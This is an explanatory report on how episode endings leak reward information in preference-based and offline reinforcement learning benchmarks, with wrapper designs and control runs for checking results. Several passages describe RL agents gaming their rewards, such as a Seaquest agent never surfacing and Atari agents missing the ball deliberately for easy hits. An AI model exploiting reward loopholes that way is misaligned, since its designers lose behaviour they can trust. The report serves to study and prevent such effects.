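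The study compared five algorithms. ATAC and PSPI are provably pessimistic, which means they are designed to underestimate the value of behaviour the data do not cover. IQL and CQL are popular in practice. The decision transformer predicts actions from a desired return and does not explicitly maximise reward. The table gives ATAC's normalised scores next to those of behavioural cloning.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
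|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, agents trained on each of the three wrong rewards did better than agents trained on the true one. The recorded episodes lasted 457 steps on average, but agents trained on the reversed reward stayed up for 998 of the possible 1,000. Reversing Hopper's reward makes it negative on almost every ordinary step, so an incentive to end episodes early would have made the robot fall as soon as possible.

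Li and colleagues attribute this to a survival instinct, a tendency to stay within the situations the data cover. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, $\gamma = 0.99$, and a pessimistic agent values anything outside the data at −200. A fall takes it outside the data. The next table compares this case with ordinary termination, after which the value is zero.

| Steps before the fall | Return if the fall is a termination | Return if the fall leads outside the data |
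|---|---|---|
| 20 | −18.2 | $-18.2 - 0.99^{20} \times 200 = -181.8$ |
| 500 | −99.3 | $-99.3 - 0.99^{500} \times 200 = -100.7$ |

Falling early is better with ordinary termination, but staying up is better for the pessimistic agent, even though each step still gives a reward of −1. Staying up is better only if the agent's value estimate outside the data is below −100, the return from receiving −1 at every step forever. In a task with these numbers, the study's settings for ATAC and PSPI allowed estimates as low as −200.

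Formally, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody programs the constraint. Write $\tilde r$ for the possibly wrong reward, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the data never cover action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \tilde r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le 0$$

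In the long run, the policy $\pi$ has to avoid behaviour that the data do not cover, and the reward matters only in choosing among policies that do so. Li and colleagues say that a dataset has positive data bias when all of those policies are good at the true task, in which case a wrong reward does little harm. Their main theorem is that pessimism and positive data bias together give a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward, provided that the data cover everything the best policy does.

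One source of this bias is that longer recordings come from better behaviour. A gridworld containing a key and lava illustrates this. Recordings that touched the lava stopped early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic algorithm reached the key with all three wrong rewards, but behavioural cloning failed on the same data. At each step, cloning chooses an action that appears in the data, but it doesn't account for whether the data run out later.

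The D4RL results broadly follow this account. In hopper-medium, the score of a recording is almost proportional to its length. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d come from many different policies, so an agent can stay within the data in more ways, and wrong rewards did more damage. HalfCheetah recordings all have the same length, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. Medium-expert data for that robot contain both mediocre and excellent ways of running for 1,000 steps, and ATAC needed the true reward to choose between them. Expert data are a special case because an agent that stays close to them acts like an expert.

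To estimate a dataset's bias, Li and colleagues divide the best possible return by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. If the best possible return is taken to be the expert's score of 100, hopper-medium gets $100/(100-91.5) = 11.8$ with ATAC and halfcheetah-medium-expert gets $100/(100-41.0) = 1.7$. A high number means that a good score is weak evidence that the agent was trained on the right reward.

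The study used the true reward to choose some settings. For every algorithm except the decision transformer, the researchers tried up to four settings that affect pessimism, separately for each dataset and each wrong reward. They kept the settings with the best true score and then trained new agents for the reported results. Someone without access to the true reward could not have chosen the settings this way.

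### Removing the termination signal

To test wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted every transition in which the robot fell, along with its termination flag. They did this because a terminal transition adds an absorbing state to the data, so an agent could stay within the data forever by falling over. This would defeat the survival instinct.

The agents therefore stayed upright even though their data contained no termination flags. They could still learn from a gap in the recordings, which included no examples of what happens after a fall.

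| | Termination leak | Survival instinct |
|---|---|---|
| Source of information | The termination flag | Which states and actions the data cover |
| Value after a fall | Zero | A very low estimate |
| Effect of a negative reward on every step | The agent falls early | A sufficiently pessimistic agent stays up |
| Possible when all episodes have the same length | No | Yes, for example with expert data |

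The two effects are distinct, but on Hopper both come from the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. Because of this rule, the dataset contains nothing after a fall. If the recordings had continued, they would have included a robot lying on the ground, and an agent could have stayed within the data without staying upright. Deleting the termination flag therefore removes the direct leak but not the rule's effect on the data.

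Deleting terminal transitions also changes the data in a way unrelated to the reward. As a control, Li and colleagues trained agents on the true reward with those transitions removed.

| Dataset and algorithm | True reward, endings kept | True reward, endings removed | Zero reward, endings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 |
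| walker2d-medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

ATAC did about as well without the endings, so its results with wrong rewards are easy to interpret. The results for IQL and CQL are harder to interpret. On walker2d-medium, CQL's score fell from 81.4 on the original data to 2.0 with the endings removed and the reward set to zero. It did just as badly with the true reward once the endings were removed, so the drop does not show that CQL depends heavily on the reward. Li and colleagues suspect that these algorithms become less stable without terminal signals. The study has no runs that combine a wrong reward with the original endings, so it does not show how IQL or CQL would perform with wrong rewards on unaltered Hopper and Walker2d data. Shin and colleagues' results help answer this for CQL but do not cover IQL.

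### Endings that mark success

Li and colleagues also tested 15 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm does things like open doors and push objects. Episodes there normally last 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds. The researchers instead ended each successful episode as soon as the arm succeeded and set the termination flag, while failed episodes ran to the time limit. They recorded 110 episodes per task, 10 from a competent scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with noise added to its actions.

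The flag made the goal an absorbing state, so an agent that reached it could stay within the data forever. Recordings of failed episodes stopped after 500 steps, so a pessimistic agent had no reliable information about what came next. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded in 82% of episodes with the true reward, 88% with zero reward, 83% with random rewards and 92% with the reversed reward. Behavioural cloning succeeded in 58%. The random and reversed rewards were never negative, so an ordinary survival incentive would have favoured wandering until the time limit.

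Results varied by task. When the arm had to open a drawer, ATAC trained with zero reward succeeded in 35% of episodes, compared with 72% when trained with the true reward and 88% for behavior cloning. Li and colleagues note that the original Meta-World data, which lack termination flags, generally have no positive bias. In these tests, the information came from a termination rule that the researchers added, and it reached the agent through both the termination flag and the coverage of the data.

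### Which datasets do recent papers use?

Some researchers responded by changing their benchmarks. In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) observed that most papers on offline preference learning had tested their methods on D4RL, even though wrong rewards could produce good policies there. They built a new dataset from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control tasks. Existing methods failed to learn many of its tasks properly, even when given many comparisons. This suggests that the new dataset is harder to solve without a good reward, though the methods may have failed for other reasons.

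Researchers still use Hopper and Walker2d. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* tests its method on both, and on kitchen tasks and a robot hand that manipulates a pen. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the medium-expert and medium-replay versions of D4RL's locomotion data, along with an existing Meta-World dataset. Its preference labels come from the true reward, except on hopper-medium-replay, where people supplied them. Human labels make the comparisons more realistic but don't change how much an agent can learn from the recordings alone.

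How much the reward matters also depends on the dataset type. On hopper-medium-expert, ATAC scored 106.4 when trained with a zero reward, slightly above the 104.2 it scored with the true reward. On hopper-medium-replay, it scored only 65.7 with a zero reward, compared with 101.5 with the true reward. For HalfCheetah, the gap was larger on the medium-expert data than on the medium-replay data. An average over robots and datasets can therefore combine tests that depend on the reward with others that hardly do.

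*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses 12 D4RL datasets from the three locomotion robots, the pen task and the mazes. Its method chooses which comparisons to request, and the paper evaluates it mainly by how well the reward model predicts unseen comparisons. That measurement involves no policy, so neither the termination flag nor a survival instinct can inflate the result.

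Averaged over all 12 datasets, policies trained with IQL on the learned rewards performed about equally well across the preference-learning methods. They matched policies trained on the true reward or fell slightly short of them. This could mean that all the reward models were good, or that the recorded data made the differences between them unimportant. Comparing the policies only with those trained on the true reward cannot distinguish the two explanations.

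## How are environments changed so that only preferences carry the task?

Researchers can choose datasets in which the reward matters, or they can change the environment so that every episode lasts the same number of steps whatever the agent does. Adding a constant to every reward then doesn't change which policy is best. But most endings carry information about the task, and a fixed episode length removes it. If a robot's fall no longer ends the episode, the agent has to learn from the preference comparisons that falling is bad.

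### The changes of 2017

Christiano and colleagues changed the robot tasks and the Atari games in different ways. In the robot tasks, instead of ending an episode when the robot fell, they added a penalty for leaving its permitted range. The agent never received this penalty directly and had to learn it like the rest of the hidden reward.

An Atari game cannot continue after the last life, so the researchers let it restart as usual but hid lost lives and finished games from the agent. To the agent, training was one continuous episode. The synthetic oracle counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong, probably because a game of Pong ends when either player reaches 21 points, so a penalty would punish winning as well as losing. The paper's list of standard Atari settings still includes treating a lost life as the end of an episode, which conflicts with the other changes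 unless the list describes only the agents trained on the true reward.

The researchers also removed clues unrelated to endings. They covered the score with a black background in all seven games, and did the same to the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They also dropped the penalty for large torques from the robots' rewards, because a person watching a clip cannot see torque.

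Human judges received written instructions about endings. In Space Invaders, for example, it was "very bad" for the player's ship to get shot. Any clip that might show the agent dying was "definitely bad", but a clip that began after the death counted as average play. The learned rewards had a mean of zero, so treating the time after a death as average play gave it a value of about zero, which is the value an absorbing state has in theory. The agent could learn this value only through the judges' choices.

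Without the falling rule, the robots could also learn new tasks. Hopper learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. By default, an episode ends when the torso tilts more than about 11 degrees, so each attempt at a flip would have ended almost immediately.

### Why does a penalty count as preference information?

A designer who adds a penalty for falling has decided that falling is bad, just like a designer who ends the episode when the agent falls. The termination flag reaches the agent without going through the oracle, but the penalty changes only the hidden reward. The penalty therefore affects the agent only if it changes the oracle's answers and the reward model learns from them.

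Suppose a robot earns a true reward of 1 per step in two 25-step segments, but falls in the second and receives a penalty of 10. The totals are 25 and 15, so the oracle prefers the first segment. If the reward model does not learn this preference and gives every step the same reward, the agent has no reason to stay upright. If a termination flag ended the episode at a fall, any positive constant reward would still teach the agent to stay upright. If the judge preferred segments with falls, the environment without termination could teach the agent to fall.

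In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with the same treatment of endings as in 2017. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an exploration game with many deadly traps, the human judges marked deaths as bad, although the game's own score does not punish them, and the agent became passive. This hurt its score, but the agent had learned the caution from the judges' preferences.

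A reward model also needs comparisons to learn a penalty, and the penalty's size is harder to learn than its direction. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing a clip worth 10 with a clip worth 11 gives the same preference label as comparing it with a clip worth 100. To learn how far apart the two larger rewards are, the model needs comparisons that connect them through clips with rewards in between. A reward model may therefore learn that falling is bad without learning whether one fall outweighs ten steps of fast running.

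### Three ways to fix the length

A designer can keep simulating past the point where the episode used to end, fill the remaining time with an absorbing state, or restart the task without telling the agent. The seals library of environments for testing reward learning includes ready-made wrappers for the last two. A wrapper is a layer of code that changes what passes between the agent and the environment.

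The table shows what happens at the step where the episode would have ended. Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward for that step, and $\hat v$ is the estimated value of the next state.

| Conversion | What the agent sees next | What the reward model has to rate | Value target | Information that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep simulating | The physical consequences, such as lying on the ground | Behaviour after the failure | $\hat r + \gamma\,\hat v(\text{fallen})$ | Any penalty the designer adds to the hidden reward |
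| Absorbing state | The same observation on every step, whatever it does | Steps in which nothing changes | $\hat r + \gamma\,\hat v(\text{frozen})$ | The frozen observation and the hidden reward assigned to it |
| Silent reset | The start of a new attempt | Steps on either side of a restart | $\hat r + \gamma\,\hat v(\text{start})$ | The visible restart and any penalty or bonus attached to it |

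All three targets include the value of a next state, so reaching the point where the episode used to end no longer sets future value to zero. If the reward model gives every step the same reward $c$, and the learner treats the final time limit as a truncation, every state has value $c/(1-\gamma)$. The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid that point, whatever the sign of $c$.

### Simulating past the failure

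The simplest change is to turn off the failure test and run the physics until the time limit. A fallen robot stays on the ground unless it gets up. The reward model rates these steps like any others, and the agent can learn from their consequences.

Gymnasium's Hopper has a setting called `terminate_when_unhealthy`, which is on by default. Turning it off lets the episode continue after a fall, so the hidden reward has to distinguish a fallen robot from a standing one. According to the environment's version history, a bug in earlier versions gave the robot the upright bonus on every step, even when it was unhealthy. Version 5 gives the bonus only while the robot is healthy.

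Whether the bonus stops after a fall can change the oracle's preference between two segments. In one, a robot stands still for 25 steps, and in the other, it lies still for 25 steps. If the bonus stops after a fall, the segments' rewards total 25 and 0, ignoring the small penalty on actions, and the oracle prefers standing. If a modified environment keeps giving the bonus to a robot on the ground, both total 25 and the oracle reports a tie. In that case, removing the termination rule would also remove the only sign that standing still is better than lying still.

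Shin and colleagues used this conversion to create three tasks from one version of CartPole. They removed the standard limits on the pole's angle and the cart's position, so every episode lasted 200 steps, the pole could swing below the track, and the cart could leave the visible area. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained a separate policy for each task using preferences over clips from these recordings. The table gives the average number of steps per episode that showed the desired behaviour.

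| Desired behaviour | Random recordings | Policy trained from preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Balance the pole | 23 | 111 |
| Spin it clockwise | 71 | 128 |
| Spin it counter-clockwise | 72 | 190 |

The standard rule ends the episode when the pole falls, long before it reaches the bottom, so no recording could have contained a full rotation. Under that rule, a constant positive reward would also have favoured balancing, whatever the judge wanted. The rule therefore limited the environment to balancing, which is only one of several tasks that the same cart and pole allow.

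The two spinning tasks are controls for each other because they use the same recordings and episode length and differ only in the preferences. A trivial reward would be identical in both tasks, so it could not explain why one policy turned the pole clockwise and the other counter-clockwise. This difference in direction is better evidence of learning from preferences than a high score on balancing alone.

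The measurements are rough. Shin and colleagues counted the pole as balanced within 24 degrees of upright, twice the standard limit. They counted a step as spinning in a given direction if the pole was moving that way while the cart was in view, so a pole that only swung back and forth for all 200 steps would score about 100 in each direction. The counter-clockwise policy's 190 steps are far above that. The clockwise policy's 128 are less convincing, although the cart may have been out of view for part of the episode.

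The balancing policy succeeded for only 56% of the episode, even with the wider limit. The study did not include a run of the same method with the falling rule in place, so it does not show how much the rule would have helped. The result does show that it is hard for a learner to distinguish balancing from the pole's other possible movements.

### Filling the time with an absorbing state

Some tasks have no natural continuation. The car in MountainCar has nothing left to do once it reaches the flag. For such tasks, seals provides `AbsorbAfterDoneWrapper`, which works as follows:

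1. When the original environment ends the episode, the wrapper passes on the final observation and reward but hides the end signal.
2. From the next step on, it ignores the agent's actions and stops running the original environment.
3. On each remaining step, it returns a fixed observation and a fixed reward. By default, these are the final observation and zero.
4. The episode ends only when a separate time limit is reached.

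A wrapper adds frozen steps to the environment where an episode would otherwise have ended. The absorbing state used in theory then becomes a state that the agent can visit and the reward model can rate. Kostrikov and colleagues made a similar correction for imitation learning, but inside the learning algorithm. Because the wrapper changes the environment, every algorithm tested there receives the same frozen steps.

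The conversion also makes the sign of the reward visible in comparisons. Before the change, any two equal-length segments from CartPole or MountainCar were tied. Now an oracle can compare 25 ordinary steps with 25 absorbing steps:

| Task | True reward for 25 ordinary steps | Reward for 25 absorbing steps | Oracle prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | +25 | 0 | Balancing |
| MountainCar | −25 | 0 | Having reached the flag |

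With the same wrapper, the oracle's preferences can train the agent to avoid the end of the episode in one task and to reach it in the other. The wrapper builds into the environment the remedy that Knox and colleagues proposed for their van preferences. It works only if the comparisons include absorbing steps. If the agent has never reached the flag in MountainCar, every clip still shows 25 identical penalties.

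The oracle's answers also depend on the reward the designer assigns to the absorbing state. In CartPole, any value above 1 would make the oracle prefer a fallen pole, while zero matches the original task.

The frozen observation still contains some of the designer's knowledge. In MountainCar's absorbing state, the car is always at the flag, and a reward model that receives several consecutive observations can detect that nothing is moving. A special observation, such as all zeros, makes the ending even easier to recognise. The reward model still needs comparisons to learn whether this state is good or bad, but it doesn't have to learn which of many physical states count as success or failure.

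### Restarting without telling the agent

The third conversion starts a new attempt as soon as the old one ends. In seals, `AutoResetWrapper` hides the end signal and resets the environment. By default, it discards the final observation, so after the last action of one attempt, the agent sees the first observation of the next. A separate time limit ends the combined episode.

Ibarz and colleagues used this kind of reset in training, which they divided into 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, each effectively one long episode. Their learning algorithm, as described, still sets the discount factor to zero at the end of an episode, which has the same effect as a termination flag. This hardly matters for the agent's own experience because it has so few episode boundaries. It could matter for the human demonstrations, which contained three to nine complete episodes per game, if the researchers left those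 endings marked.

A silent reset can erase the task from the hidden reward. CartPole's true reward is +1 on every step, so if the pole returns to upright after each fall, an agent that drops it constantly earns as much as one that never does. MountainCar has the same problem with −1 per step. The designer therefore has to add a penalty for failure or a bonus for success. With a penalty of $p$ for each fall and one fall every $T$ steps, the average true reward in CartPole is

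$$1 - \frac{p}{T}$$

At $p = 10$, this is 0.5 for an agent that drops the pole every 20 steps and 0.98 for one that lasts 500. An oracle can now tell them apart by preferring clips without a fall.

If the agent can gain something by failing, the size of the penalty matters too. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface before its air runs out. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to surface, and they attribute this to the removal of episode boundaries. An agent that stays underwater has more time to shoot enemies, and the points it gains outweigh the small penalty for the end of the game. In the original game, a player that runs out of lives also loses the chance to score more points, but with a silent reset, a new game starts immediately and the agent can carry on scoring.

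The best-known of their setups, which combined preferences with demonstrations, scored about 500 on Seaquest, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the true reward. The missing episode boundaries explain only part of this gap. The comparisons also did not show how much more a player earns by collecting divers and bringing them to the surface than by shooting. The agent trained on the true reward received it on every step, while the judges compared clips covering less than 1% of the other agent's experience.

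A restart can even be useful to the agent. In Pong and Breakout, human judges prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Ibarz and colleagues report that it was then sometimes worth missing the ball to get an easy hit when play resumed. Burda and colleagues' curiosity agents had reason to avoid restarts, which took them back to familiar scenes.

The restart may also reveal information to the reward model. *Don't override terminal observation when using AutoResetWrapper* (PavelCz, 2022), a discussion among developers of seals, gives the example of CoinRun, a game that rewards the player for reaching a coin at the end of a level. If the final observation is missing, the rewarded step appears to take the player straight from the level to a new starting point. A reward model could learn that a sudden jump is good without learning anything about coins.

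PavelCz added a second mode that keeps the final observation and inserts an extra step for the reset. The agent's action on that step has no effect, and the environment's reward for it is zero by default. The jump at the reset is still visible, but it no longer coincides with the reward for finishing. A reviewer objected that this still creates a fake transition and that a reward of zero is not appropriate for every task.

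In CartPole, every real step earns +1, so a zero for the reset acts as a small penalty for falling. In MountainCar, every real step earns −1, so the same zero acts as a small bonus for reaching the flag. The default zero happens to encourage the right behavior in both of these standard examples, but in a task with negative rewards that ends on failure, it would make failing slightly attractive. PavelCz responded by letting the designer choose the reward for the extra step, and the original mode remained the default.

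### What do current tools do?

*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) divides the library's environments into two groups. Diagnostic tasks each test one aspect of an algorithm. Renovated environments are versions of popular benchmarks, including the simulated robots, without side channels such as episode boundaries or a visible score. Their observations also include everything needed to calculate the reward. Hopper needs this change because its reward depends on how far the torso moves forward, and the standard observation leaves out the robot's horizontal position.

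Environments with fixed-length episodes can still contain other clues to the reward. seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications* notes that the library's Atari games have constant-length episodes but that most still show the score. A reward model could learn to read the score without learning how the game works. The library has a separate wrapper that covers chosen parts of the screen, so a researcher has to check whether an experiment uses it.

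The imitation library is stricter about episode length. By default, it stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL, AIRL or its version of Christiano and colleagues' preference-learning method on a task with variable-length episodes. The check does not apply to behavioural cloning. Setting `allow_variable_horizon=True` overrides the check, but the developers do not officially support this use and will not tune their algorithms for it. They argue that better scores under those conditions would not represent real progress.

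The error is a useful safeguard because it requires researchers to opt in to informative endings. But it depends only on episode length, and fixed-length episodes can still leak reward information through a visible restart, a frozen observation or a score on the screen.

Other common tools expose terminations by default. Gymnasium's switch for Hopper leaves termination on. The standard Atari preprocessing in Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of learning algorithms, sends a termination signal whenever the agent loses a life, according to the library's *Atari Wrappers*. The order of the wrappers therefore matters, because the leak returns if a researcher hides the endings and then adds a wrapper that reports lost lives as terminations.

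### What does a fixed length cost?

The most obvious drawback of removing termination is wasted experience. If an untrained Hopper falls after 50 steps, ending the episode at each fall allows 20 attempts at hopping in 1,000 steps. If the simulation continues instead, the robot makes one attempt and spends the other 950 steps on the ground, unless it learns to get up.

The judges also have more behaviour to compare. In Shin and colleagues' random recordings, the pole was balanced for only 23 of the 200 steps, so in about 78% of randomly chosen pairs of moments, neither would show a balanced pole. Such pairs can teach the agent how to spin a pole but little about how to balance one. Christiano and colleagues warned their contractors to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen and many clips they could not judge because it was off the screen. Time spent on the latter produced no data.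 In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy, and failures are most common at that stage.

Judges also need rules for situations that the original designer excluded. For Hopper, the contractors' first priority was movement to the right, and height was a tiebreaker. By that standard, a robot that wriggles forward on the ground ranks above one that stands still. Termination would have ruled out wriggling, so nobody would have had to compare the two.

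The simulation may become less reliable. Gymnasium's standard CartPole covers pole angles only up to 24 degrees, but the pole in the modified version can turn through a full circle. In Hopper, switching off the health rule also removes a check that ends the episode when other readings leave the range from −100 to 100. For simulated robots, mujocolab provides a separate check that ends a simulation when the physics produces infinite or undefined numbers. This check is sensible, but it again allows the agent's behaviour to end the episode. If the learner records that ending as a termination, a negative reward could encourage the agent to break the simulator.

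Scores from the converted environment also can't be compared directly with scores from the original. PavelCz recommends treating the wrapped and unwrapped versions as different environments. A researcher comparing a preference-trained agent with one trained on the true reward therefore needs to train and test both in the same version.

### Time limits the agent cannot see

Fixed-length episodes still end, and the agent usually cannot see how many steps remain. If the learner records this end as a termination, some reward information can leak again. Suppose a 200-step CartPole episode continues after the pole falls, the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step, and the pole falls after 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the return from a state with $n$ steps left is $100\,(1 - 0.99^n)$.

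| State of the pole | Steps left | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 181 to 200 | 85 |
| Fallen | 1 to 180 | 54 |

Every episode has the same total return, so balancing gains the agent nothing. But upright states come early, when many rewards remain, and fallen states come late. An agent that cannot see the time may attribute this difference in remaining reward to the pole's position. If it bootstraps from the average remaining reward for each state, it will try to keep the pole upright even though the reward contains no information. A reward of −1 would reverse the difference and make falling look better.

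The learner can prevent this by treating the time limit as a truncation, which makes both values 100 in this example. Pardo and colleagues used this method with their hopping robot. If the limit is a real part of the task, the agent should instead see the remaining time, as Gymnasium advises, so that it can learn that a state is worth less near the end.

### What happens after the old ending?

The choice of conversion can also change which behaviour is best. For example, a delivery van can take a quick job worth 40 points in total, which takes 10 steps, or a slow job worth 50, which takes 20. The episode lasts 200 steps, without discounting.

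| After a delivery | Quick jobs | Slow jobs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The van waits in an absorbing state | 40 | 50 | Slow |
| The van starts again | 20 × 40 = 800 | 10 × 50 = 500 | Quick |

An absorbing state and a silent reset both fix the episode length, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But they define different tasks, since an absorbing state suits someone who wants one delivery and a silent reset suits someone who wants as many as possible. Clips that never reach a delivery don't show which task the person wants, so a reward model trained only on such clips can't learn it.

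Knox and colleagues suggest that researchers commonly force tasks to a fixed length partly because the partial-return model cannot determine the reward's constant when episode lengths vary. A fixed length solves that problem for the learner, but it requires an assumption about what happens after success or failure. A paper that uses a fixed length should therefore state how it converted the task and what the hidden reward is after the point where the original episode would have ended.

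## How can a result be checked, and when may informative endings stay?

If an experiment uses a standard task with its default settings, a reader can tell from the documentation whether episode endings could have helped the agent. Measuring how much they helped takes extra training runs.

### Which standard tasks end early?

The table below gives the current default rules. The rules for CartPole, MountainCar and Hopper come from Gymnasium, and those for the other robots come from the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Half Cheetah* and its page on Humanoid. The time limits for DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World come from EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Suite* and its page on Meta-World. The last column shows which constant reward would help an agent that had learned nothing from preferences.

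| Task | What terminates an episode | Step limit | Helpful constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Failure: pole more than 12° from upright, or cart more than 2.4 units from the centre | 500 | Positive |
| MountainCar | Success: car reaches the flag | 200 | Negative |
| Hopper | Failure: torso at or below 0.7, or tilted by 0.2 radians or more | 1,000 | Positive |
| Walker2d | Failure: torso height not between 0.8 and 2.0, or tilt of 1 radian or more | 1,000 | Positive |
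| Ant | Failure: torso height outside 0.2 to 1.0, or infinite or undefined readings | 1,000 | Positive |
| Humanoid | Failure: torso height outside 1.0 to 2.0 | 1,000 | Positive |
| HalfCheetah | Nothing | 1,000 | Neither |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Nothing | 1,000 | Neither |
| Meta-World | Nothing, unless the experimenter makes success end the episode | 500 | Neither, or negative if success ends the episode |
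| Atari | End of the game and, with common preprocessing, each lost life | Varies | Positive in Breakout, unclear in Pong |

On the four robots that can fall, a policy trained on a positive constant reward can also earn a lot of true reward, because the true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays within its permitted range. A robot that stands still for a full episode collects 1,000 points from this bonus in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, and 5,000 in Humanoid, where the bonus is 5 per step. Gymnasium's reward threshold, the score at which a task counts as solved, is 3,800 for Hopper and 6,000 for Ant, so standing still earns 26% of the threshold in Hopper and 17% in Ant.

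CartPole's optional setting `sutton_barto_reward=True` makes the reward 0 on ordinary steps and −1 on the step that ends the episode. Under the default reward, a synthetic oracle rates any two segments of equal length as tied, but with this option it prefers a segment without a fall to one with a fall. An agent can then learn the task from the comparisons. It can also still learn the task from a constant positive reward, because the termination rule is unchanged.

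Tasks with the same name can have different termination rules. "Hopper" in Gymnasium ends when the robot falls, while "Hopper" in the DeepMind Control Suite always runs to its time limit. Rules can also differ within one library. According to a comment in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, the standard version of a humanoid task ends early if the torso leaves an acceptable range, which distinguishes it from the "hard" version. A paper therefore needs to give the library, the version and any changed settings.

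### Robot arms judged by AI models

Some recent preference-learning experiments, such as those in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, use a vision-language model to judge a simulated robot arm. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) trained agents this way on five Meta-World tasks. The model scores how well each image in a segment matches a written description such as "open the door", and the segment with the higher total score is marked as preferred. People label some of the pairs for which the automatic label is doubtful. The method achieved similar or better success rates than earlier methods with about half as many human labels.

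Meta-World's defaults suit such a study because an episode continues after the arm succeeds. But the library includes `AutoTerminateOnSuccessWrapper`, which ends the episode on success. If researchers use it during training, a negative reward on every step encourages the arm to finish the task, whatever the judge prefers. Any Meta-World paper is therefore worth checking for use of this wrapper in training.

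Using the wrapper only for testing is harmless if the policy no longer learns. According to the Farama Foundation's *Evaluation*, a test episode counts as a success if the arm completes the task at any moment, so stopping there does not change the result. The same page also covers meta-learning tests, where an agent practises on new tasks before the final measurement. The evaluation code for these tests is written for an active wrapper and passes the termination signal to the agent during practice, so the agent could learn from the endings. Researchers can also end an episode at success without the wrapper. For example, the sample code in the Farama Foundation's *Expert Trajectories* stops recording a demonstration as soon as the arm succeeds.

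How researchers use the vision-language model also matters. Many earlier methods used its score for how well an image matches a description directly as the reward. This score lies between −1 and 1, and its zero point is unrelated to whether an episode should continue. If the score were positive on most steps and success ended the episode, the arm could collect more reward by hovering just short of the goal than by reaching it. Ghosh and colleagues use the scores only to compare segments, so a constant added to every score cancels, and the zero point of the final reward depends on how the reward model is built.

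### Training without preference information

Researchers can find out how much of a score comes from preferences by repeating the experiment with rewards that contain no preference information. The repeats need the same learning algorithm, settings, training time and number of random seeds as the main experiment. Each run in the table tests a different explanation for a good score.

| Control run | What a good score would show |
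|---|---|
| +1 on every step | Prolonging episodes is enough |
| −1 on every step | Ending episodes quickly is enough |
| 0 on every step | Something other than the reward drives the behaviour, such as an entropy bonus |
| Untrained reward model | The model's initial weights happen to suit the task |
| Shuffled preference labels | The training procedure works without the judge's opinions |
| Learned reward plus or minus a constant | The score does not depend on a zero point that the comparisons left open |
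| Termination switched off | The method works without the ending rule |

Both constants are necessary because an algorithm can do well with one and fail with the other. The run with the constant set to zero matters most for algorithms that add rewards of their own. For example, Ghosh and colleagues build on PEBBLE, which trains policies with soft actor-critic, a method that adds an entropy bonus. PEBBLE also lets the agent explore without supervision before it sees any preferences. A control run should keep that stage so that gains from exploration are not mistaken for gains from preferences.

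Researchers should report an untrained reward model's results for each seed separately, because an average would hide differences in sign like those in the EarlyTerm tasks.

To shuffle the labels, the experimenter keeps the segment pairs but randomly reassigns the judge's answers among them. If each position wins equally often, the best prediction is 50% for every pair, which gives a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A reward model reaches this loss by giving all segments the same partial return. A large network may memorise the shuffled answers instead, so the experimenter should check that the loss on new pairs stays at 0.69 or above. Everything else stays the same, including normalisation and the output function, either of which can set the sign of the reward. In online training, the experimenter has to shuffle each new batch of answers.

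Reversing every label is a harsher test, because the agent should then learn the opposite of the judge's preferences. It would also catch code that accidentally swaps the labels, which is a common error. The labelling rule printed in *Preference VLM* assigns the win to the segment with the lower match, which contradicts the paper's definition of a label. This is probably a misprint, since the agents did well on tasks that do not end early by default. In CartPole, a program with this error could still train a good agent if the learned rewards happened to be positive.

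Shifting the learned reward by a constant tests whether the result depends on the reward's zero point. The experimenter can add enough to make every output positive in one run and subtract enough to make every output negative in another. If the agent does well with the positive rewards and fails with the negative ones, its success depends on the survival incentive. Repeating both shifts in a fixed-length version of the task shows whether large rewards cause trouble for some other reason, such as unstable value estimates.

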